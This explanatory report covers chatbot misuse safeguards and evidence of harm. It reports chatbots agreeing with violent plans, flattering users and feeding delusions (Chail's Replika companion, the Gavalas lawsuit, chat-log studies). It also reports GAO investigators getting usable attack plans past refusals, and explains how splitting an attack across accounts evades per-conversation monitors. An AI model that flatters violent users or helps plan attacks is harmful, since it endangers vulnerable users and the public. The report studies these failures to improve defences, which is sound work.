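Suppose a monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If someone splits a harmful project across ten conversations that each score 0.3, all ten pass because the monitor scores each one separately. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 would stop the project but would also block a lot of ordinary work. A better classifier may not solve this, since each piece may really be harmless on its own.

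Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a standard monitor on cybersecurity tasks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false alarm rates, the monitor caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among several accounts.

They then built a monitor with memory. It gives each new request an ordinary suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to group it with similar conversations from any account. The monitor keeps the most suspicious conversations in each group and adds up their scores. When the total passes a threshold, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the new request. About 99% of requests never need this last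 step, so they face almost no delay.

The researchers hid divided attacks in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations. When they allowed the monitor with memory to refuse 1.47% of harmless conversations, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor. To catch 85%, it had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the standard monitor. The monitor with memory also caught attacks about 30% earlier. A monitor that reacts only at the final step may be too late.

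Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. The researchers used the weaknesses the testers found to improve the monitor. People who try jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same one, even when they change accounts. The tests unexpectedly showed that the monitor could use this pattern to recognise repeated attempts that a standard classifier would have treated as new.

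Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem. Its advantage was larger when there were only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real service would have far more than 100. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because a company could hardly refuse 1.47% of all legitimate conversations, and on a large service that would be too many for people to review. The monitor seems more useful for deciding which groups of accounts deserve a closer look than for blocking conversations automatically.

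Nobody has shown that the method works equally well for weapons projects. The pieces of a cyberattack may share more vocabulary than the pieces of a missile programme, which can include mathematics, purchasing and ordinary programming. Innocent people, such as forty students with the same assignment, can also resemble a coordinated group. Any system that compares strangers' conversations intrudes on their privacy, and the experiments weren't designed to measure how much.

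An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that detectors that check single prompts struggle when a task is split across several, and that defences with memory "show promise". Companies are starting to look beyond single prompts. Anthropic, for example, aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

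### Where the developer's control ends

Refusal training is the only defence described here that comes with an open-weight model. The classifiers, access checks and account records are part of the developer's service, which someone running the model on their own computer doesn't use.

Later fixes don't reach that person either. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, the company could apply it to every user at once because they all reached the model through services it could control. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version or take the old one off its website, but anyone who has already downloaded the old version can keep it and pass it on. If researchers discover a weakness next year, people will still be able to exploit it in copies downloaded today.

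Even the refusals may not last, as the two versions with their refusals removed showed in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. The rankings did not split between open and closed models, and some open-weight models with their refusals intact did well. With open-weight models, poor refusal training is therefore less of a concern than the fact that even good training offers no lasting protection after release.

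Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, try removing the model's refusals, and decide whether the resulting model would be too dangerous to publish. After release, many people use open-weight models through other companies' hosting services, which can run classifiers and ban accounts as a developer can. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models and wants more attention to how companies evaluate and distribute them.

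Open-weight models also limit what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. In the 2025 benchmark, the adversary has both a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them, and the questions are ones that the weaker model can't answer well and the stronger one refuses. A closed model's safeguards matter most for those questions. If a model without safeguards can already give the same answer, a refusal may only delay the attacker by a few minutes. Such a model is more likely to be able to give simple advice for a conventional attack than expert help with a difficult biological project, but the range of questions it can answer grows with each more capable open-weight release.

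## What help with carrying out an attack do chatbots give when tested?

Someone planning a simple attack doesn't need an open-weight model if an ordinary commercial chatbot will help. Two investigations tested whether popular chatbots do. In one, US government investigators worked for hours to get past the safeguards. In the other, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who hinted at violence and then asked for help. Both groups asked for operational advice, and the government test also covered making a weapon.

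### The government's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO released its findings on 18 November 2026. Its *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four platforms that GAO found to be the most used in April. GAO ran the tests that spring without the companies' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

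GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and referred to them by letter, so readers can't tell which product gave which answers. When a platform refused a request, the investigators used common techniques for getting round safeguards. GAO didn't publish the techniques or the prompts.

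Safeguards on all four platforms refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators still got usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. The answers covered how and where to carry out an attack and, in most cases, when. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Some of the safeguards acted too late to stop the chatbots from helping. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Removing an answer does little good once the user has read it. Suspending an account can cut off further help, which could matter more in a real plot lasting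 months than in a test that took less than a day.

The platforms also often refused. Kevin Walsh, one of the GAO officials responsible for the report, said one company had sorted more than 300 of the investigators' prompts by how its model responded. About a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and in the remaining third the model steered the conversation towards something less harmful. Walsh told FedScoop that this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators still got the information they were after.

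A model can refuse nearly all harmful requests and still give a persistent user an attack plan, because the user can keep asking. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of a user's requests, and each request has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real requests aren't independent, since users learn from each refusal, and one answer is rarely enough for a plan. But a company can still be right that its model responded safely almost every time while GAO is right that the safeguards failed.

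### How good were the plans?

GAO checked the answers through its own research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". Walsh said the experts confirmed that both kinds of attack could have worked. For safety, the investigators changed some of the checks and didn't test every instruction.

The investigators also found errors in the chatbots' answers, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). One proposed date didn't match a scheduled event. Some maps were wrong, including one with misplaced roads, and another answer overlooked walls that would have been in the way. Such errors could spoil an attack by someone who trusted the chatbot completely. A fluent, detailed answer can still be wrong about the physical world, and the investigators found these errors only because they checked.

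GAO's investigators put the attack plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO assessed whether the chatbots' information could help someone plan an attack, and said that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond that information.

The test shows what professional investigators could do with a chatbot, other sources and experts to check the result. It doesn't quite support Hassan's stronger claim that a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and leave with a concrete playbook in less than 12 hours. A frightened or impulsive person working alone might give up after the first refusals, or fail to notice which answers were wrong. The attackers whose chats police have released mostly asked scattered practical questions and don't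 seem to have asked for a whole plan.

On the other hand, the investigators were at a disadvantage because they had little time, were working on scenarios they had been given, and had no interest in carrying them out. A real attacker might know a place or a weapon well and need help with only one part of the plan.

### What the companies replied

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions GAO used as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and the companies have since released newer models. The test therefore can't show how easily someone could get the same help today.

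But any slow audit will face this objection. GAO worked on this one from December 2025 to October 2026, and AI companies now release new models every few months. If a finding about an old model never counts against a new one, no government audit at this pace could count against a product people are using. Auditors could avoid the problem by keeping their scenarios secret and repeating the test whenever a company releases a major model.

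OpenAI ran a similar test, giving a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed. The new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It also refused the prompts behind the three original responses that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies.

This is good evidence that the newer model handles those requests better, but weaker evidence that the investigators would fail if they tried again. They wrote their requests for an older model and presumably changed their approach each time it refused. A replay repeats the old requests regardless of the new model's answers, while a person would respond to a new refusal by trying something else. GAO would need to run a fresh test, with the same time limit and investigators free to adapt, to find out whether they could get around the new model's refusals.

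The figure of three responses in 325, or just under 1%, also looks hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that every platform gave it a usable plan. This may be because OpenAI judged individual responses, while GAO judged whole plans. An investigator can assemble a plan largely from answers that are each acceptable on their own. GAO's plans also contained material from elsewhere.

OpenAI argued in its reply that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO answered that its methodology had more information on this, and that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack. That answer is correct but doesn't settle how much the chatbot contributed. A model that suggests an idea gives more help than one that agrees with an idea the investigator already had. GAO could show the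 difference by marking each element of a plan as the model's suggestion, the investigator's suggestion or the result of outside research. It could share that record with the companies in confidence, without publishing the plans.

Anthropic said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, though it didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards. GAO has good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to the companies that have to fix the weaknesses.

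Google pointed to its testing before launch and its rules against dangerous uses. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates some kinds of accounts differently from others, so GAO's results may not apply to all of its users. It also said it had improved every layer of its technology since the test, including the model's ability to refuse requests whose harmful intent is hidden.

### Four trials and no comparison

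Anthropic also objected that GAO had run too few trials to compare the products, and GAO agreed. Each platform was tested on only one scenario, so any difference in helpfulness could have come from the product or the scenario. It could also have come from chance, since the same investigator might get a different result from the same chatbot on another day. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which product got which task, but four platforms were too few for it to make the two groups comparable.

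Four attempts, all successful, are also too few to show much about how often such attempts would succeed. If the true chance of success were only one in two, investigators would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding all four times. The test is much better evidence that such attempts can succeed. One success against each product is enough to refute any claim that the safeguards in the version GAO tested would stop a determined tester using common techniques.

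The more important disagreement is about what the chatbots added. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months. It adds that they could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily have turned up. Anthropic replied that GAO had not compared its results with those of people who planned the same attack without a chatbot. GAO agreed that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure how much time the chatbots saved.

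GAO measured the hours its investigators spent with the chatbots, but it only estimated that the work would otherwise have taken "weeks or months", and the finding is striking mainly because of that estimate. The estimate may well be right, since chatbots quickly collect and combine scattered information for all sorts of purposes. But the investigators were experienced and used other sources as well, so they might also have worked quickly with a search engine. GAO could have tested this by giving a second team the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and the same other sources, but no chatbots.

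GAO usually ends its reports with recommendations to federal agencies, but this one has none because it concerns private companies' products. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before companies release their models, and regular updates afterwards. The test supports the case for checking safeguards independently, since the companies learned of these failures from an outsider. It provides less support for requiring models to meet any particular standard, because it doesn't show how much harm a failure would cause.

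### Posing as teenagers

GAO's investigators worked hard to get past refusals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and CNN studied how chatbots respond to users who give them clear reasons for concern. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios, set in the United States and Ireland, included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings motivated by religious hatred.

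The researchers wrote clues into the conversations. According to ASIS International, these included racist and anti-Semitic ideas, political hostility and the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. A question about a public place or a firearm can be innocent on its own, but it is much more worrying when it follows these clues and comes from a user who is supposedly 13. The study therefore tested whether chatbots used the context of a conversation, which a test of single prompts can't do.

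The researchers collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot, with each chatbot giving four per scenario. They checked whether each response gave the supposed attacker practical information that helped him, and whether it discouraged him. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines discouragement as recognising violent intent and warning the user about safety or the moral or legal consequences. A chatbot could refuse without discouraging, for example by saying only that it couldn't help. It could also warn the user and then answer anyway, so counting only warnings would make some chatbots look safer than they were.

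The ten chatbots tested gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in about 12%, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. One chatbot refused 68% of the time, while another helped every time.

The chatbots differed even more in how often they discouraged the user. One did so in 76% of its responses. If all ten gave the same number of responses, the other nine did so in an average of only about 5% of theirs. Another chatbot refused more than half of the requests but didn't reliably discourage the user. A plain refusal withholds one piece of information from a teenager who is thinking about violence, while a reply that takes the violence seriously and points to a crisis line might lead him to talk to someone.

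The Center argues that the best results show that effective safeguards exist and that other companies have chosen not to use them. The first claim is strong, because all the chatbots faced the same scenarios in the same two months and some usually refused, so the technology of the time allowed it. The claim about other companies' choices needs more evidence. All the scenarios were violent, so a chatbot that refused every question would have got a perfect score for refusing. To judge whether a company had made a poor choice, readers would also need to know how often its chatbot turned away a student writing about gun laws or a teenager asking about the news.

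Researchers could use the same comparison to measure how much the clues mattered, by asking the practical questions again in conversations without any sign of violence. A chatbot that gave the same answers in both would not be using the context, while one that gave far fewer answers after the clues would be responding to them, but not consistently. These failures would need different fixes, and the overall rate of assistance doesn't distinguish between them.

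### Why the rates need care

Gizmodo called the study's findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The sample of 720 responses is large enough to show that assistance was common across these products, but each chatbot's score is imprecise. For a chatbot that helped 75% of the time, 72 independent responses would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Responses to the same scenario are probably not independent, because a chatbot that misses the danger in one reply is likely to miss it in the next. If a chatbot always helped in either all four responses to a scenario or none of them, the margin would be about 20 points. Small differences between chatbots could therefore be due to chance, though large ones would still be meaningful.

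The score is also a poor measure of how useful the help was. An answer can count as assistance even if a search engine would give the same information in seconds, such as the address of a public building. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which counted only help that went beyond a web search, about a third of responses gave such help. The two tests used different models and prompts, but the stricter standard probably explains part of the gap.

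Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center, said a user could move within minutes from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The study supports this as a description of the conversations, but it can't show that they would have led a real teenager to go further, since the researchers had no violent impulse and knew beforehand what they would ask.

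Its results are nevertheless more relevant than GAO's to an inexperienced person who doesn't know how to get past a refusal, while GAO's are more relevant to someone who keeps trying. A company could do well in one test and badly in the other. A model trained to detect troubled users might still fail when an investigator shows no sign of trouble. Making safeguards hard to get round would help little with requests that they never flag as dangerous.

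Several companies told CNN that they had made changes after the study. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Meta had made a fix it didn't describe, Microsoft had added safety features to Copilot, and Google and OpenAI had introduced new models. Others said that they regularly evaluate their safety measures. A fix could range from better recognition of violent intent to a block on phrases in the published examples, and only testing with new scenarios would show which. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, pointed to its prominent disclaimers and said that the conversations are fictional. Practical information about a real place is just as usable when a fictional character provides it, though Character.AI's response may be a reasonable answer to complaints about a character's opinions.

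## Do chatbots encourage people towards violence?

A chatbot that gives no practical information can still make an attack more likely if its replies strengthen the user's intention. It might agree with a plan the user has already stated, deepen a grievance or delusion without mentioning violence, or propose violence to someone who hadn't brought it up. There is good evidence that chatbots have agreed with violent plans and deepened delusions, at least with people who were already in trouble. The evidence that they propose violence unprompted is much weaker and comes mostly from allegations in a lawsuit.

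### Jaswant Singh Chail and his companion

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning with treatment in a secure hospital. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge quotes from Chail's chats with a chatbot and weighs the evidence of three psychiatrists, so the public record of this case is unusually good.

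Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. By the time of his arrest they had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. That is more than 200 a day. Within three days of joining, he had told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him.

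The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* reports that when Chail told his chatbot companion he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise". Five days later he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Chail already had the plan, and both replies agreed with it. The companion also fed a delusion by agreeing that the two of them would be united in death, a prospect Chail told a psychiatrist had been quite a big motive.

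But when Chail told the companion on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two months after the event, he told the police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. This was his own account, and an officer had already seen him and begun to approach. Hilliard nevertheless accepted that the memory was why Chail abandoned the plan.

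In the extracts the judge describes, the companion objected to Chail's death but never to the Queen's. An affectionate character could easily produce both kinds of reply, since it would support what the user wanted and protest at losing him. The reply that may have helped to stop him therefore probably did not come from a safeguard against violence.

### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, took his own life in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March. The family's lawyer says Gavalas had turned to Google's chatbot, Gemini, for comfort during a divorce and to talk about video games.

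*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the family's allegation that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was conscious, was his wife and was being held in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The lawsuit says that Gemini guided him on a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" there, and that he went to the area with knives to intercept a truck, which never appeared. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced him that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service, and later urged him to end his life.

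If this is accurate, Gemini did far more than agree with him. It supplied the enemies, the mission and the reason for it.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company says its models generally perform well in such conversations but "are not perfect". According to Fortune (2026), the statement also links to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Gemini 3 is newer than the model Gavalas used, and the tests weren't about violence towards others.

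The hotline referrals seem to contradict the lawsuit's claim that there were "no safeguards at all". They are compatible with its narrower claim that no human ever intervened, because a model can suggest a hotline without alerting anyone at the company. The family's lawyer told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had reached Google's human reviewers.

Nobody has yet publicly established who first brought up violence. The father found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages, according to The Wall Street Journal. NDTV reports that they show Gemini trying to intervene at least 12 times, but that Gavalas kept steering the conversation back into a fictional story and the model often followed. On that description, the two built the story together. Complaints tend to quote the worst replies, so a court would need to read the messages just before the mission came up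 to find out whether Gemini proposed it. In April 2026, AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* recorded that Google had not yet filed an answer to the complaint.

In a separate lawsuit, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her. A chatbot that makes a relative look like an enemy could be dangerous even if it never mentions violence.

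### How often it happens in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages in the logs. Two researchers then read all 133 user messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts, and confirmed the label for 82 of them.

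The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but the introduction and the chart both give a third, so the lower figure may be an error. In 59.6% of cases the chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind the violent thoughts. This doesn't necessarily mean approval, since a good therapist would often do the same.

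The chatbots did better when users expressed suicidal thoughts. They discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of those cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The comparison is rough because only 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts, but companies may have put more work into conversations about suicide than into those about violence.

In one exchange, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend told a chatbot he would find a way to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. It advised him to delay the violence, but it also approved of it and treated his delusion as true.

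These people took part because something had gone badly wrong, so the figure of a third does not apply to ordinary users who express a violent thought. Most of the conversations were also with a model that companies have since improved on. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would respond, using excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. Each of 18 model set-ups replied to every user message in the excerpts, given the real conversation before it, and another language model scored the replies.

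Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 51.0% of replies discouraged violence, and between zero and 14.9% facilitated it. The low figures for discouragement look worse than they are because the score counts every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages about something else. A model that firmly objected once and then moved on would score badly. Each measure is also based on conversations with only four people. All the models were given the same excerpts, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages themselves.

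One company's older model discouraged violence in 7.2% of replies and facilitated it in 9.3%, while a model it released 16 months later discouraged it in 51.0% and facilitated it in 0.7%. But across the companies, neither a model's size nor its release date reliably predicted how well it did.

Other researchers have used simulated users, who are easier to recruit and can't be harmed. Moore and colleagues cite one such test in which many models confirmed delusions and another in which every model tested reinforced them. Both tests were more about false beliefs than violence. The two studies of real logs looked at how chatbots respond after a user has expressed a violent thought, so they can't show how often a chatbot proposes violence unprompted.

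### Why a model might go along with it

The most familiar explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. If people tend to prefer the reply that agrees with them, the model learns to agree. This is mostly harmless when a user is planning a holiday, but the model could also agree with a user who is planning violence.

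In the 19 users' logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, a broad category that includes restating what the user said. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, which could be especially harmful to someone who already believes they have a special mission. One psychiatrist in Chail's case thought the app's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions, and another thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement.

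Role-play can have a similar effect. Chail briefly questioned the fiction when he asked his companion app whether it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was a robot through and through. The next day it restored the fiction by telling him their love was real.

A model may also give harmful replies because it treats the conversation as fiction. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Moore and colleagues found that one of these often justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. That justification is reasonable when the user also sees the conversation as fiction, but one participant in the earlier study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A model has trouble telling when a user has stopped pretending, because the conversation can still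 look like the same story.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long exchange full of devotion or conspiracy can influence its later replies. *DelusionEval* tested one recent model with more of the real conversation included before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. It also discouraged violence less often.

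For every 100 extra messages, replies that discouraged harm fell by about four percentage points and delusional replies rose by about four, but replies that facilitated harm did not detectably change. The effect of length remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the conversation, so the model wasn't simply copying its earlier replies. The conversations in this test were far shorter than Chail's 5,000 messages, or the more than 1,000 that NDTV says Gavalas exchanged with Gemini in a single day.

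Memory of earlier conversations is the least studied of the suspected causes, and *DelusionEval* didn't test it. Without memory, a model starts each conversation fresh. Some users in the earlier study tried to prevent that by carrying coded messages from one session to the next, to keep what they thought of as their own chatbot alive. A memory feature could do this automatically. It could also make a model safer, because a model that remembered a threat from last week might take a vague remark today more seriously.

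### Can a chatbot calm someone down?

Companies can build chatbots that object to violence. The best models in *DelusionEval* objected far more often than the worst, as did the best chatbot in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. Neither test measured whether these objections change what people do.

The closest experimental evidence comes from therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This suggests that talking to a chatbot can help people in distress. But developers designed that chatbot for treatment, and wanting to hurt someone wasn't why the patients had come.

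According to the same researchers, discussing violent thoughts can help patients, while indulging violent fantasies may make things worse. A good reply would therefore take the person's anger or fear seriously without agreeing that violence is justified. In the logs, chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind violent thoughts more than three times as often as they discouraged the violence.

Hotline numbers are the most common remedy, but they have clear limits. Google says Gemini repeatedly offered one to Gavalas, and he still died. Many users in the chat-log study were in crisis repeatedly, so the researchers doubt that phone numbers work for everyone. They suggest that trained crisis responders could join the conversation directly. That might reach people who would never call, but strangers would then read some very private messages, including those of people who were never in danger.

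### Would they have acted anyway?

Chail's Replika companion can't have given him the idea of killing the Queen. Hilliard found that Chail had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he was mentally ill, and had applied for jobs that might bring him closer to her. In September he was searching for information about a royal Christmas. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

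The companion could still have affected whether he went through with it, since many people who plan violence never carry it out. Its approval may have kept him from losing his nerve in the last weeks. But Chail also said that imaginary figures, some of whom he had known since childhood, told him he was on the right path. He would probably have felt encouraged even without the app, though he wouldn't have had its reply about living to remember. The judge made no finding on how much the chatbot added to his resolve, and the evidence doesn't allow even a rough estimate.

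The Gavalas case could turn out to be stronger evidence of a chatbot's influence. The published accounts mention no violent plan before he began talking to Gemini, and if the logs show that Gemini introduced the mission, it would be hard to explain the mission without the chatbot. Even so, nobody was hurt near the airport, and it is impossible to know what he would have done if a truck had come.

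He might also have become deluded about something else. People have long worked new technology into their delusions, and a well-known 1919 study described patients who believed a machine was influencing them. Unlike that machine, a chatbot can answer people and add details to their story.

Collecting more cases of attackers who used chatbots won't show whether chatbots prevent more attacks than they cause, because people whom a chatbot talked out of violence seldom come to anyone's attention. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot they want to hurt someone, and ten of them would have attacked if chatbots didn't exist. The chatbot dissuades three of the ten but pushes two others into attacking, so there are nine attacks instead of ten. Investigators would find nine chat logs, some full of encouragement, and no trace of the three people who gave up. If the chatbot had instead dissuaded two and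 pushed three into attacking, there would have been eleven attacks, and the logs could look much the same.

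## How much does the help change what an attacker can do?

Researchers can estimate how much a model's practical help changes what people can do by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups' results. The difference is called uplift. The Chail and Gavalas cases can't be tested this way because nobody can rerun them without the chatbot.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people attempt a difficult laboratory project. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have an AI model. Sixty of the 100 people without the model work out the right method, compared with 90 of the 100 who have it. In each group, only one in ten of those who know the method has the manual skill to carry it out, so six people finish without the model and nine finish with it.

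The uplift is three percentage points, which makes the success rate one and a half times what it would be without the model. The model's answers are right 90% of the time, but 60 people would have found the method anyway, and 27 of the other 30 can't put it into practice. A tester who graded only the answers would report 90% and miss this difference. If nobody in either group could put the method into practice, the uplift would be zero, however good the answers were.

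The result also depends on what the comparison group has. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company compared its new model with an existing open model to find out how much its own release would add to the risk. That is a sensible comparison for a company about to publish a model, but if each new model only has to be no worse than the last, a series of releases could add up to a lot of uplift over a search engine without any one of them looking dangerous.

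### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

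Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitated part of the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it by a factor of about 2.6.

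The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for the success rate to roughly double, from about 19% without models to 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, so the result can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Several other results point to some benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. On the core task that people found easiest, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished,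 so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

In the logs, the models often got materials wrong on a task that required exactly the right ones, which may help explain why they didn't help more. People with models requested their first materials sooner than people without them, but chose correctly about as often. On the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users of the models did no better than light ones. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with models came to think less of them, while people without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

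The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks.

The models have also changed a lot since that summer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. Its developers also had a 2025 model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then completed a piece of real laboratory work. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill, though getting access to one is itself an obstacle. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

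### Better results on paper

Models have helped people much more in tests that don't involve a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that plans by people who had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the 25% average for people who had only the internet.

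But all the participants with the model still made errors that the graders counted as critical failures. Possibly none of their plans would have worked, so a score 2.53 times as high doesn't mean that 2.53 times as many plans would have succeeded. The groups also had only eight to ten people each, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute looked for such trials at seven AI developers and listed one only for Anthropic.

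A 2026 study gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This makes sense because a model can do much of a computer task itself, whereas in a laboratory it has to explain the task to someone who may never have done similar work.

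Earlier null results are also weak evidence of what a model can do now, because the trials that found a large effect used later models. Anthropic points out that a 2023 experiment, designed similarly to its planning trial, found no significant difference between people with and without a model. Gupta and colleagues list another null result among 30 experts who used Claude 3 in 2024.

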